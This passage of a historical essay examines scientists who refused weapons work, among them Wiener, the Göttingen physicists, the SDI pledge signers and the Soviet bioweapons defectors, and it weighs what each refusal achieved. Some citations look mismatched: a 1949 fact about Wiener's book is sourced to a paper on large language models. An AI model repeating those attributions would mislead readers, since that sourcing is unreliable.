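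A fairer test is what each man had good reason to expect. Chang knew that China had threatened war over a Taiwanese bomb, that his government was hiding the work from the United States, which protected it, and that a hawkish general wanted weapons within months. On those facts, stopping the programme was reasonable, even though he could not know who would govern Taiwan in thirty years. Hall was right that a monopoly on such a weapon was dangerous, but at 19 he knew very little about the government he was arming. Fuchs knew or should have known more, because by the time he began spying, Stalin had made a pact with Hitler and had many of his old comrades shot after public trials.

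## Public refusals: Norbert Wiener, the Göttingen physicists and the pledge against Star Wars

Fuchs, Hall and Chang each decided in secret what a foreign government should know. Scientists who refuse in public claim less authority, because they withhold only their own work, give their reasons, and leave everyone else free to disagree. But if the programme can easily replace them, their refusal can achieve something only by persuading other people.

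### Wiener's letter to a missile engineer

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, spent part of the Second World War working out how to predict an aircraft's path so that anti-aircraft guns could hit it. Afterwards, an engineer who was developing guided missiles asked him for a copy of a paper Wiener had written for the government. Wiener refused, and in January 1947 the *Atlantic Monthly* printed his reply as *A Scientist Rebels* (Wiener, 1947).

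He admitted in the letter that refusing would not keep the paper from the engineer, who was free to request it from the government agency that owned it. "I can only protest pro forma," Wiener wrote. He was glad that the paper was out of print, because the request gave him a chance to raise the moral issue in public. He also sent the letter to other scientists, his main audience, so that they could decide for themselves what to do if they received similar requests.

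Scholars had customarily given information to anyone who seriously asked for it, but Wiener thought that after Hiroshima and Nagasaki they could no longer assume that doing so was innocent. In his view, the atomic scientists had ended up giving unlimited power to the people they least trusted to use it. He knew he was censoring his own ideas, but preferred that to military censorship in which scientists had no say.

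Some of Wiener's claims were too strong. He wrote that guided missiles could only kill foreign civilians indiscriminately and would give Americans no protection, but guided missiles can also shoot down bombers, which was the aim of his own wartime research. He also thought spreading information about a weapon made its use practically certain. Nuclear weapons have since spread to several countries, but nobody has used one in war since 1945.

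In *Pure Science*, an article in the Trotskyist newspaper *Labor Action*, Fenwick (1947) called Wiener's refusal honourable but of limited use, and noted that Wiener knew this. Fenwick thought some of Wiener's critics had lower moral standards but better logic.

In the same letter, Wiener made a more demanding promise, not to publish any future work that "irresponsible militarists" could use to do damage. He could not keep to the reasoning behind it. Triclot's *Norbert Wiener’s politics and the history of cybernetics*, which identifies the engineer's employer as Boeing, describes how Wiener came to think that other people would soon reach the same results, perhaps without caring about the consequences. He decided it was better to publicise the new technology, particularly computers, and warn people about it. The older chemist makes the same argument to George about taking a job, but Wiener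 accepted it only for ideas, not for his own labour. He left computer research, which depended mostly on military money, and worked on artificial limbs and similar devices for disabled people.

Wiener's wartime report on prediction came out as a book in 1949, according to *How Large Language Models (LLMs) Extrapolate* (Cao, 2025). It may have been the paper the engineer wanted, in which case anyone could buy it two years after Wiener refused to send it. There is no sign that his letter slowed American missile work, and nobody knows how many scientists turned down a request because of it.

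### What the German physicists said at Farm Hall

In 1957 eighteen West German nuclear scientists publicly refused to work on atomic weapons. Several of them had worked on Germany's wartime uranium project, and admirers such as Jeremy Stone believed they had already refused once, by keeping the bomb from Hitler.

The German nuclear project began in 1939, and Werner Heisenberg was its leading theorist. In 1940 his younger colleague Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker told the army that a reactor could produce a new element usable as an explosive. Early in 1942 the army concluded that a bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war and gave up control of the research. That June Heisenberg gave Albert Speer, the armaments minister, no hope of a quick result. The physicists were still trying to build a working reactor when the Allies arrived.

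The best evidence of what they had intended comes from Farm Hall, a country house near Cambridge where the British held ten German scientists from July 1945 to January 1946. British intelligence had hidden microphones in the rooms. When one of the Germans wondered whether they were being recorded, Heisenberg laughed and said the British were too old-fashioned for such methods. The government kept the transcripts secret until 1992.

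On 6 August the prisoners heard about Hiroshima. Heisenberg at first refused to believe that the bomb was atomic. Weizsäcker suggested they had failed because the physicists had, on principle, not wanted to succeed. Otto Hahn, the chemist who had helped to discover fission, replied that he did not believe this, though he was thankful they had failed. Erich Bagge, a younger physicist, thought it absurd for Weizsäcker to speak for all of them. Heisenberg said they would not have had the courage in 1942 to ask the government for 120,000 workers. He added that at the bottom of his heart he had been glad to be working on a reactor and not a bomb.

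That night Heisenberg also explained to Hahn why he thought a bomb would need about a ton of uranium-235, an estimate that was far too high. If he had known the right figure in 1942 and hidden it from Speer, he had little reason to give Hahn a wrong one in private three years later. His defenders point out that within about a week he gave the others a nearly correct lecture, so the problem was well within his abilities. I think he had probably never done the calculation carefully, but it is hard to tell why. A physicist might neglect it because he did not want a bomb or because he thought one was out of reach.

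Max von Laue, who was at Farm Hall although he had not worked on the project, wrote in 1959 that the others had developed their version of events in conversation there, led by Weizsäcker. He did not remember anyone raising an ethical point. The project's scientists also had an ordinary reason to keep the research going. In *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses at universities* (Altmann, Amaldi and colleagues, 2025), the historians Mark Walker and Monika Renneberg write that as the war turned against Germany, scientists came under growing pressure to find posts that counted as indispensable to the war effort, and the alternative was often the army.

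The transcripts show that some of these men were relieved to have failed, but are poor evidence that anyone failed on purpose. Even Weizsäcker made his claim only after he knew what the Americans had done.

### The Göttingen declaration

In April 1957 Konrad Adenauer, the West German chancellor, told reporters that tactical nuclear weapons were just a further development of artillery. His government wanted them for its new army. A week later, on 12 April, the eighteen scientists published their reply from Göttingen. Six had been at Farm Hall, including Hahn, Heisenberg, von Laue and Weizsäcker. Max Born also signed. He had stayed out of the British and American bomb work and had since returned to Germany.

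The Göttingen physicists began by pointing out that a single tactical weapon could do as much damage as the Hiroshima bomb, and that nobody knew how to protect a large population from hydrogen bombs. They did not claim to be able to advise the great powers. They accepted that mutual fear of the hydrogen bomb was helping to keep the peace for the moment, but thought it unreliable in the long run. They argued that a small country such as West Germany would protect itself best by voluntarily giving up every kind of nuclear weapon. None of them would take any part in making, testing or using such weapons, but they wanted to help develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes.

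That last offer gave them some leverage, because the government wanted reactors and had few other experts. Adenauer was angry at first and said the scientists did not understand foreign policy. On 17 April he received five of them. The statement from the meeting said West Germany would not produce nuclear weapons, and that the government therefore had no reason to ask the country's nuclear scientists for help with them.

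West Germany promised its allies in 1954 that it would not make nuclear weapons on its own territory, so Adenauer was repeating an existing commitment when he gave the Göttingen physicists the same assurance three years later. Writers have nonetheless made a great deal of the physicists' protest. An article in Science for the People (1988), a magazine run by radical American scientists, said that the protest "completely killed" a government plan for an atomic bomb.

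The real dispute was over American nuclear weapons for German forces, and the scientists lost it. Adenauer's party won an absolute majority that September. In March 1958 parliament voted to equip the army with the most modern weapons. German units received aircraft and missiles that could carry nuclear warheads, but the Americans kept control of the warheads. The 1954 promise did not cover work abroad. In November 1957, seven months after the declaration, the defence minister, Franz Josef Strauss, secretly agreed with France and Italy to cooperate on nuclear weapons research. Charles de Gaulle ended the cooperation when he returned to power the following year.

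The declaration had more effect on the public. It turned a technical subject into a national argument, and a large protest movement against nuclear arms followed in 1958. Its signers, who included the country's best-known physicists, also warned later governments that they would not work on a German bomb. It is uncertain how much their refusal would have mattered, because West Germany's allies were determined to prevent a German bomb anyway, and no government ever asked the physicists to build one.

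### Rules for whole universities

Many German universities now have a civil clause, a commitment to do research only for peaceful purposes. The first two clauses predate the Göttingen declaration and came from the Allies rather than from scientists acting on conscience. Altmann and colleagues trace the first to the Technical University of Berlin in 1946, where the occupying powers banned military research because the university had helped to develop the V-2 rocket. The second followed in 1956 at the new nuclear research centre in Karlsruhe, after the Allies pressed Adenauer's government to keep the centre's work peaceful.

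Later clauses mostly came from inside the universities, after long discussions among researchers, students and staff. At Frankfurt, the students voted on the clause. More than 70 universities and research institutions now have one. The declaration may have helped by making refusal respectable, but I have not found evidence that it led directly to any clause.

If one professor turns down a weapons contract, a civil clause stops a colleague at the same university from taking it, but the work can still go elsewhere. The German defence ministry, for example, has paid for military research at the Fraunhofer Society, a network of applied research institutes, since the mid-1950s.

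A civil clause, which commits a university to civilian research, also binds researchers who disagree with it. A joint committee of Germany's main research funder and its national academy has objected that some clauses may conflict with the constitutional freedom of research. Supporters reply that researchers are not really free if a shortage of civilian money pushes them into military work. Since Russia's invasion of Ukraine, governments have begun to oppose civil clauses. In 2024 Bavaria passed a law that bans them and pushes its universities to cooperate with the army.

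### The pledge against Star Wars

In March 1983 President Reagan called on scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete" by finding a way to stop missiles in flight. One part of his Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), commonly called Star Wars, was Livermore's X-ray laser, which would have taken its power from a nuclear bomb. But most of the programme dealt with other lasers, particle beams, interceptor rockets, sensors and computers.

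Refusing to work on SDI was different from refusing to build a bomb, because SDI was meant to be a defence. Reagan argued that defending people was morally better than threatening to kill the other side's population. About 90 scientists publicly agreed with him, including John Wheeler, who had worked on the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought that the defence would let some missiles through, that the Soviet Union would respond by building more missiles, and that even an imperfect defence could be useful to a country that struck first. Those are partly technical claims, so a scientist's moral case for refusing depended on whether she was right about the engineering.

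In the summer of 1985 two physicists at the University of Illinois, John Kogut and Michael Weissman, and two at Cornell, Lisbeth Gronlund and David Wright, began circulating a pledge to refuse money from the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). An early Cornell version, which Physics Today printed that July, said that the programme and its political acceptance depended crucially on the participation of individual scientists. The extracts of the later text published by the American Physical Society put more weight on politics. They said that researchers who took the money would lend their universities' names to a dubious programme, and that the signers hoped "to persuade the public and Congress" to oppose it.

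The scientists who signed the pledge had good reason to think that SDI officials wanted to use their names to gain political support. James Ionson, who ran the office that gave SDI money to universities, had told researchers that academic participation would bring prestige and "influence the Congress to be more generous". MIT's president, Paul Gray, answered, "This university will not be so used", according to Physics Today's *Star Wars and the debate among physicists*. *Low Profile for SDI Work on Campus* reports that when Charles later asked Ionson whether he had set out to win support on campus, Ionson called the idea "absolute garbage".

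By 1986, 3,850 faculty members and senior researchers had signed the pledge, along with 2,850 students and junior researchers. The signers included majorities in many leading physics departments, including 75 per cent of the physics faculty at Princeton. NZPA-Reuter's *Scientists vow to spurn ‘star wars’* reports that scientists at Princeton said they hoped to create the impression that the scientific community did not support the programme.

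### What physicists thought, and whether they should press each other

Petitions attract people who already feel strongly, so the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group that opposed SDI, paid a polling firm to interview 549 physicists chosen at random from the APS directory. The results appear in Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize*.

| Question | Against SDI | For SDI |
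|---|---|---|
| Is it a step in the wrong or the right direction? | 54% | 29% |
| Should the country deploy it? | 62% | 23% |
| Should the country test it? | 49% | 43% |
| Should laboratories do basic research on it? | 21% | 77% |

The physicists also agreed, by 83 to 11 per cent, that the Soviet Union could develop effective countermeasures. Opposition to the programme was strongest among those who said they knew most about it. This is a partial answer to Arno Penzias, a Nobel laureate at Bell Laboratories, who thought it dishonest to use his standing as a scientist against a programme he had not studied.

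But the last row of the table shows that most physicists approved of basic research on SDI, which was what its officials mainly wanted from universities. The signers were therefore refusing the part of SDI that their colleagues objected to least. They could defend this only by saying that the government was using harmless projects to win support for a dangerous programme, as Ionson had more or less told them.

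Jack Ruina, an engineer at MIT, shared their worries about SDI but objected to the boycott. In *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom* (1987), he argued that academics are right to judge each other's work on its merits, but that the university suffers when they also press colleagues over "what cause is just". Siekevitz replied in *SDI Threatens More Than Academic Freedom* that the funding itself resulted from political pressure and that scientists should be free to tell each other why they were resisting it.

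I think Siekevitz has the stronger argument about the pledge itself, since it was voluntary and nobody lost a grant for declining to sign. A much more direct threat to academic freedom came from Donald Hicks, a senior Pentagon official, who told the Senate that he was not particularly interested in giving research money to people who were outspoken against the department's aims. Ruina's worry still has some force for students, who may find it hard to refuse a petition from someone who will examine their thesis. It also applies to outright bans, such as the one that the Tufts University faculty voted for but the administration declined to enforce.

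### Whether the programme ran short of scientists

The university office had received about 3,000 inquiries from scientists interested in SDI money, but this figure can't be compared directly with the 6,700 signatures. Ionson spoke of 2,700 to 3,000 proposals and said that each involved at least three people, which would make the people willing to take the money at least as numerous as the signers. Many signers had presumably never planned to apply, so their promise took nobody away from the programme.

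The signers were also concentrated in physics, although SDI depended more on engineering. At Illinois 53 of the 73 physics faculty had signed by the end of September 1985, according to Physics Today, but the petition had made less headway among the engineers. At Cornell between a fifth and a quarter of the electrical engineering faculty were interested in SDI contracts. J. R. Shealy, an electrical engineer there, used SDI money to grow semiconductor crystals. Lieutenant Colonel Simon Worden of the SDI office pointed out that very little of the programme was basic research.

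Most SDI work took place in industry and government laboratories, where signing the pledge could amount to promising to resign. More than 2,000 current and former laboratory scientists instead signed *An Open Letter to the U.S. Congress* (1986), which asked Congress to limit SDI to exploratory research and did not require signatories to stop their own work. Meanwhile, spending cuts in civilian science were pushing people towards SDI. When Livermore closed a large fusion experiment, some of its staff had to move to an SDI project or find another job.

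A few refusals removed people with relevant skills. David Parnas, an expert on weapons software, resigned from a $1,000-a-day SDI advisory panel in 1985 because he thought nobody could write a program that would work reliably in its first real battle. Richard Ruquist, a physicist with 27 years in defence research, left a contractor in 1987. Both then argued publicly against the programme, which probably mattered more than the loss of their skills.

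When Science for the People asked about the boycott in October 1987, the SDI office said that it had had "absolutely no impact", because the programme already had a large and capable staff. Ionson said that two second-rate scientists were as good as one first-rate one, which suggests he had failed to recruit some of the people he wanted. I have found no record of an SDI project that stopped because nobody would do it, so the older chemist's argument about labour supply was close to right.

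### What happened in Congress

The effect on Congress is harder to dismiss. Physics Today's *SDI* gives the budgets and the Pentagon's missile defence spending plans from before Reagan's speech. The figures here are in billions of dollars.

| Fiscal year | Planned before the speech | Requested for SDI | Granted | Share of request granted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 1.74 | 2.00 | 1.62 | 81% |
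| 1986 | 2.10 | 4.01 | 3.11 | 78% |
| 1987 | 2.55 | 5.41 | 3.53 | 65% |

Congress cut Reagan's first request for SDI before the pledge existed, though it gave the programme more money every year. Budget growth fell from 92 per cent in 1986 to 14 per cent in 1987, and by then Congress was refusing a third of what Reagan asked for. SDI's budget was still about a billion dollars larger than that of the programme the Pentagon had planned without him. It levelled off at around $4 billion a year towards the end of the decade.

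The pledge was one of several reasons for the cuts. In May 1986, when its organisers announced their totals in Washington, 49 senators signed a letter complaining that the budget was growing faster than the technology. They had also heard from laboratory scientists, computer experts and their own staff, and they were worried about the federal deficit. J. Bennett Johnston, a Democratic senator who opposed the programme's growth, said that the scientists "tore the veil of hype" from it. A congressional aide told *Science for the People* that he could not separate the boycott's effect from that of other pressures, "but it all adds up". Both men opposed SDI and were praising their allies, so they may have exaggerated. General James Abrahamson, who ran the programme, had no such motive. In the autumn of 1985 he had dismissed the opponents as a few diehards, but a year later he admitted that their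 signature campaign was "having a lot of impact".

My guess is that the pledge cost SDI some hundreds of millions of dollars at most. It did so by stopping the administration from saying, as Reagan had tried to, that scientists supported the programme. An opinion poll could also have shown scientists' opposition, but thousands of people turning down money were harder to ignore.

The programme's goals shrank too. By the start of 1987 its managers had shelved space-based lasers, cut back work on electromagnetic guns and lost some of their enthusiasm for the X-ray laser. Some of Reagan's allies in Congress wanted to drop the more exotic weapons and quickly build a simpler ground-based defence. SDI officials blamed budget cuts. Aides to three Democratic senators, after interviewing more than 75 people who had worked on the programme, blamed technical failures, Physics Today reported. If the aides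 were right, much of this cutting back would have happened without any protest. In 1991 President George H. W. Bush reduced the aim to stopping a limited attack, and two years later the Clinton administration closed SDI under that name.

Supporters of SDI could say that the protesters were weakening a useful bargaining chip, since fear of the programme had helped persuade Mikhail Gorbachev to negotiate. The physicists in the survey agreed, by a narrow margin, that it might have some value in bargaining. But the cuts did not prevent the 1987 missile treaty, which became possible when Gorbachev stopped insisting on limits to SDI, as Sakharov had advised.

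## Biological weapons: the American programme that ended and the Soviet one that grew

The physicists who pledged to refuse Star Wars money may have slightly reduced the programme's budget. American biologists who campaigned against germ weapons in the 1960s saw a larger result when President Nixon renounced biological weapons altogether in November 1969. The Soviet Union signed the treaty that followed, then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme any country has had. Outsiders learned its size mainly because two of its senior scientists left.

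### How biologists came to do the work

In December 1942 Ira Baldwin, a soil microbiologist at the University of Wisconsin, attended a meeting at the National Academy of Sciences without knowing its purpose. A colleague told him that Academy scientists had been working with the military for over a year to find out whether germs could be practical weapons. *The Mighty Microbe Can Go to War* (Vogel, 2021) describes how Baldwin and other leading microbiologists then organised the research at Camp Detrick, later Fort Detrick, in Maryland.

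Baldwin later said it took him about a day to accept the idea. He thought war was immoral because it killed people, and that it made little difference how they died. By that reasoning no weapon could be worse than any other, although many governments had agreed in the Geneva Protocol of 1925 not to use gas or germs in war. Fear of the enemy was a better justification. Britain and Canada had begun their own programmes because they thought Germany had one. In fact Hitler had forbidden offensive work on germ weapons, so the Allies had overestimated the Germans here too. Japan did have a programme. Its scientists experimented on prisoners and tried to spread disease among the Chinese, and after the war American officials protected them from prosecution in return for their results.

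Theodor Rosebury, a microbiologist at Columbia University, helped write a 1942 report that encouraged the Academy's group, and then worked at Detrick. He later wrote that the scientists there had settled the ethical question much as those at Los Alamos had, by thinking of the war as a fire they had to put out. After the war he lectured against germ warfare. Critics like him had a harder task than the atomic scientists, because no biological attack had shown the public what the weapons did, as Hiroshima had for the atomic bomb, and much of what they wanted to discuss was secret.

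Others stayed on during the Cold War, for motives that Vogel finds ranged from patriotism to military money. In exchange, the Army chose what they studied and often stopped them from publishing. Several presidents of the microbiologists' professional society had worked on biological warfare, and leading advisers to the military helped limit dissent among their colleagues.

The American Society for Microbiology's *President's Message* (1967), a newsletter from its Northern California branch, shows this arrangement starting to break down. Since 1955 the society had supplied a committee to advise the Army's biological laboratories. Committee members needed security clearance and were exempt from the society's usual three-year limit on service. The branch wanted to know whether the committee helped the society or only the Army, and whether it should keep its conclusions secret from other members.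 It called a meeting that November and invited a retired general who had run the Army's research and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg. One speaker said the Army was deluded if it thought the committee carried the profession's endorsement, since its members were simply people who were interested in biological warfare and could get clearance.

### The petition, the boycott and Matthew Meselson

In September 1966, 22 scientists started a petition to President Johnson. They delivered it on 14 February 1967 with more than 5,000 signatures, including those of 17 Nobel laureates. Kramer reports in *Over 5000 Scientists Ask President To Ban Chemical-Biological Warfare* that three of the four people who took it to the White House came from Harvard. One of them was the molecular biologist Matthew Meselson.

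The request was fairly modest. According to the press release *U.S. Scientists Ask Review of Chemical and Biological Weapons Policy* (1967), the scientists wanted a high-level study and a clear policy of never using gas or germs first. They also objected to the riot gas and crop-killing chemicals that American forces were using in Vietnam. The petition fell well short of opposing any future development of biological warfare, which is the position that the Nixon Foundation's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2012) attributes to the signers.

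Johnson's science adviser, Hornig, was sympathetic. In *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology*, Hornig (1967) told Johnson that the group had thought responsibly about the problem and was not just making a disguised attack on the war. He suggested that Johnson announce a policy of no first use, with exceptions for riot gas and herbicides. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, agreed with such a statement but did not want to push it through over the objections of the Joint Chiefs of Staff without an urgent reason. The memorandum ended with two options, and Johnson marked neither.

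In April 1968, as Detrick celebrated its 25th anniversary, some biologists boycotted a scientific symposium it was sponsoring. The laboratory could go on making weapons without their papers, so the boycott could deny it only respectability. *Our Responsibility*, an editorial in the journal *Nuclear Applications* that August, mentioned the boycott and raised the familiar worry that a country which avoided a line of research because of its awful consequences could not know whether another was "busy cornering all the trump cards". The Soviet Union tried to do something close to that after 1972.

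Meselson himself talked to officials. He had worked at the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in the summer of 1963 and visited Detrick, where an officer told him that germ weapons would be much cheaper than nuclear ones. Meselson thought this was a strong reason for the United States not to develop them. It already had nuclear weapons, which few countries could afford. If it pioneered a cheap way to kill on the same scale, poorer countries and eventually smaller groups could copy it. Officials could accept this argument even if they had no moral objection to germ weapons.

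Meselson was also unusually lucky that his Harvard colleague Henry Kissinger became Nixon's national security adviser. The Nixon Foundation says the two ran into each other at an airport when Kissinger was looking into the subject. Meselson then sent him papers on the weapons' risks and limited usefulness. Other scientists also wrote to Kissinger. Slater (1969), the president of the Salk Institute, told him about a day-long July meeting of 29 biologists, lawyers and arms control experts, most of whom Kissinger already knew well.

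### Nixon's decision

The public outcry that prompted the government's review was mostly about chemical weapons. In March 1968 more than 6,000 sheep died near an Army test range in Utah. A year later, as Time's *The Dilemma of Chemical Warfare* describes, the Army planned to send about 809 railway carloads of old poison gas across the country and dump it in the Atlantic. Congressional critics stopped the shipment. Representative Richard McCarthy asked what American policy on these weapons was, and a *New York Times* editorial of 7 April 1969, quoted by CBW Events, complained that nobody outside the government could find out how much they cost. National Security Council staff later admitted that there was no coherent national policy.

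On 30 April Melvin Laird, the new Secretary of Defense, asked for a review because he expected more criticism. *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001) collects the declassified papers, including a memorandum of 22 October from Lee DuBridge, Nixon's science adviser, who had opposed the hydrogen bomb in 1949. A panel of the President's scientific advisers had recommended ending all offensive biological work and destroying the stocks. DuBridge agreed, and wanted Nixon to publicise the decision widely, because earlier policy had left a "large reservoir of skepticism, cynicism, and incredulity".

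The National Security Council met on 18 November. *U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy* (Mauroni, 2014) reprints the minutes. General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, first argued for keeping the biological stockpile. He said the stockpile was small and cheap, at $7 million a year for agents and delivery systems, and that being unable to respond to an attack would be a catastrophe. DuBridge replied that disease takes perhaps two weeks to develop, so a country could not retaliate quickly, and that nobody knew how far an epidemic might spread. Wheeler soon gave way. "We don't feel as strongly about BW [biological warfare] as about CW [chemical warfare]," he said, and he accepted a small defensive research programme.

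Laird was more worried about losing the chemical weapons, which he thought the country needed as a deterrent. He complained that people who opposed germ warfare also went after chemical warfare, and he wanted to separate the two and give up only the biological weapons. The evening before, he had told Kissinger by telephone that nobody could support biological warfare, though people could support biological research. Nixon said public relations were very important. He also suggested moving some of the research to the health department, because "that relaxes the scientists".

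He announced the decision a week later. The table compares it with what the petitioners had asked of Johnson.

| Request in February 1967 | Decision in November 1969 |
|---|---|
| A White House study of policy | The National Security Council had just finished one |
| No first use of chemical or biological weapons | No use of biological weapons at all, and no first use of lethal or incapacitating chemicals |
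| An end to riot gas and crop-killing chemicals in Vietnam | Both remained in use |
| Ratification of the Geneva Protocol | Nixon promised to send it to the Senate, which approved it in 1974 |

The petitioners got more than they had asked for on biological weapons, but no limits on the chemicals being used in the war. North Vietnam called the announcement a fraud for that reason.

### What the scientists contributed

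*The Ban on Biological Weapons* (Ramsden, 1971), a thesis by an American Army major, concludes that doubts about military use were the deciding reason for ending the American programme. The Council had come to think that germ weapons were useful mainly to a country that struck first, and so were a poor deterrent. Nixon seems to have agreed. His speechwriter William Safire remembered him saying that if anyone used germs on the United States, the country would reply with nuclear weapons.

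But the military's low opinion of the weapons is easy to exaggerate. Laird acknowledged that he had to overcome opposition from the chiefs. Jonathan Tucker, reviewing a history of the programme for *Issues in Science and Technology* ("Biological warfare"), writes that it had finally reached fruition after 25 years when Nixon closed it. The generals gave up weapons that worked, at least in trials, because they did not value them much and had others they valued more.

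Some of the doubts also came from scientists. DuBridge made the case about slow retaliation in the meeting, and Meselson had made similar arguments in his papers for Kissinger. The scientists' influence on Nixon therefore cannot be fully separated from that of the practical objections. In *A Farewell to Germs* (2002), his history of the decision, Tucker gives weight to Meselson, Laird and Nixon's desire for some good news on disarmament during an unpopular war. Nixon certainly wanted the credit. Wampler reports that the next day Nixon had Kissinger tell the White House staff that Johnson could never have managed it.

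If no scientist had campaigned, the dead sheep and the gas trains would probably still have forced a review, and a programme with so little support might have shrunk to defensive research within several years. A complete public renunciation was less certain. The options before the Council included continuing offensive research and keeping germs that make people ill without killing them. Britain's proposal that summer for a treaty against biological weapons alone made renunciation easier, but somebody in Washington still had to argue for it.

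Meselson may have mattered more in the argument over toxins, poisons that living things produce, which Nixon had not mentioned. He wrote to Kissinger's office about the omission, and his side won. Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons* says that Nixon ended military research on toxins in February 1970 because of Meselson alone, but that is too generous. Members of Congress had also complained about the omission, and the Joint Chiefs thought only one toxin was worth developing.

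The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), the secret order behind the announcement, limited the research to defence but allowed work on "offensive aspects" where defence required it. Such an allowance is hard to avoid, because nobody can design a vaccine or a detector without knowing about the agent it targets. The allowance also meant that foreign governments had to trust the Americans about what happened inside the laboratories.

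### The Soviet programme after the treaty

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned the development, production and possession of germ weapons but did not provide for inspections. American arms control officials had said in 1969 that inspections would be difficult to design, and the United States had little reason to insist on them for weapons it was giving up anyway. The Soviet Union, which had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s, signed the treaty in April 1972 and expanded its programme.

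Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist and vice-president of the Academy of Sciences, helped persuade the Soviet leadership that the new molecular biology had military uses and that the country was falling behind. He may have believed this, but he also had a professional interest, because military money was a quick way to rebuild Soviet genetics, which Stalin and Khrushchev had let the crank agronomist Trofim Lysenko ruin. Weapons work thus gave biologists some of the protection and support that physicists had got from the atomic bomb.

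In about 1974 the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian maker of vaccines and medicines. It did make some, so its staff had a true answer when asked what they did. The Defence Ministry paid for the secret part and kept its own separate laboratories. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), the fullest history, by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, puts the total workforce at its height at around 60,000 people, perhaps half of them in Biopreparat. The figure is uncertain because it relies heavily on former officials' memories, and it includes guards, technicians and people who mostly did civilian work. Even if the true number was half that, the Soviet programme was far larger than the American one Nixon had closed.

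### How its scientists explained themselves

Ken Alibek, then called Kanatjan Alibekov, was a young army doctor when he joined Biopreparat in 1975. In his memoir, *Biohazard* (1999), he recalls a KGB officer telling him that the Soviet Union and the United States had both signed a treaty forbidding biological weapons, but that the Americans were lying. Alibek says he readily believed this. He thought he was helping to protect his country from a surprise attack. He later became Biopreparat's deputy head.

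The Soviets were wrong to believe that the American programme had continued, but they had some grounds for suspicion. A congressional inquiry in 1975 revealed that the CIA had secretly kept a small stock of germs and toxins after Nixon ordered their destruction. Wampler thinks that such revelations, and the leeway in the rules for defensive research, helped to convince the Soviets that the Americans had never stopped. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, has written that the FBI also used a double agent to feed Moscow false reports of a continuing programme. If he is right, the reports were meant to make the Soviets waste money, but they also gave Soviet scientists a reason to break the treaty.

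This excuses a junior researcher more than it does the people in charge. An official who accepted the story about American cheating still had to explain how a secret programme would help. The Soviet Union denied having these weapons, so they could not deter anyone. They could be used only for retaliation or a first strike, and the country already had thousands of nuclear weapons for retaliation. Laird had seen the same weakness in the American stockpile.

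Other scientists had more ordinary reasons. Igor Domaradskij, a microbiologist who helped plan the programme in its early years, wrote in his memoir, *Biowarrior* (2003), that he had thought the work a patriotic duty. It also let him do genetics with good equipment when civilian laboratories were poorly supplied. He quarrelled constantly with his superiors about incompetent management, stifling secrecy and who should run the laboratory but, like Kapitsa in his quarrel with Beria, he was not objecting to the weapons.

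Many of the staff also knew very little. Security officers prepared several levels of cover story. They might tell a technician that the work was civilian, and a more senior colleague that it was for defence against germ attack. When a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk accidentally released spores in 1979 and more than 60 people died, the government blamed contaminated meat. Meselson, whom the CIA consulted, thought the story plausible for years. After the Soviet Union collapsed, he led a team to the city, and in 1994 the team published evidence that the victims had lived or worked downwind of the laboratory. His arguments had worked against the American programme, where enough was public for an outsider to judge, but they did not help him detect a secret programme in another country.

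### Pasechnik and Alibek leave

Vladimir Pasechnik directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad. In October 1989, on a business trip to France, he contacted the British, who flew him to London. He said he had wanted to do medical research and could no longer bear what his institute was doing. He told the British that Biopreparat was a weapons organisation and that the whole programme was perhaps ten times as large as Western intelligence had thought.

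Analysts had suspected for years that the Soviet Union was cheating, but they disagreed about how much. A serving director could settle the question in a way that a single accident could not. In May 1990 the British and American ambassadors complained jointly in Moscow, and Margaret Thatcher and President George H. W. Bush each raised the matter with Gorbachev soon afterwards. Neither government told the public, because both were negotiating with Gorbachev over German unification and missile cuts and did not want to give his opponents a scandal. Their silence was understandable, but it let the Soviet side answer slowly and in private.

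Gorbachev's officials denied that the Soviet Union was breaking the treaty but eventually agreed to visits. In January 1991 British and American experts toured four Biopreparat sites. Alibek, one of the hosts, later described how his colleagues had cleaned the buildings, prepared their answers and wasted the visitors' time with long lunches and speeches. The visitors still saw enough to be sure that Pasechnik had told the truth. By Alibek's account, Gorbachev had signed an order in 1990 to end the offensive work, but the head of Biopreparat had inserted a line requiring the organisation to stay ready to resume production.

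In December 1991 Alibek went with a Soviet delegation to inspect American sites, including Fort Detrick. He expected to find weapons but found abandoned or converted buildings. When officials at home still wanted a report saying that the Americans had a programme, he concluded that they did not care whether it was true. He resigned early in 1992 and reached the United States later that year. Pasechnik had seen the organisation mostly from one institute, but Alibek had helped to run it and could describe its factories, its plans for wartime production and its links with the military.

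Pasechnik left while the programme was running, and he gave two governments the evidence to confront Moscow. Alibek left after President Boris Yeltsin had made the most important admission, telling Bush in February 1992 that the programme existed. In April Yeltsin banned work that broke the convention, and he also acknowledged that the military had caused the deaths at Sverdlovsk. Alibek mostly added a sense of how much Russia was leaving out of its official account.

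The programme would probably have shrunk drastically even without Pasechnik or Alibek, because by 1992 the Soviet Union had collapsed and Russia could barely pay its scientists. Pasechnik may have brought the first foreign visits forward by a year or two, and he made it much harder for Yeltsin to continue the denials. Nobody could force Moscow to close its plants the way the Americans had forced Taiwan to after Chang's defection. Kazakhstan was a closer parallel, since its new government let American experts dismantle a huge production plant that Alibek had once run.

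In September 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to allow visits to each other's sites. Teams visited several civilian sites in 1993 and 1994, but the process then broke down over the Russian military laboratories. Outsiders have never been able to inspect the main military laboratories. The American government said in 2021 that it believed Russia still had an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

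### Why one group protested and the other did not

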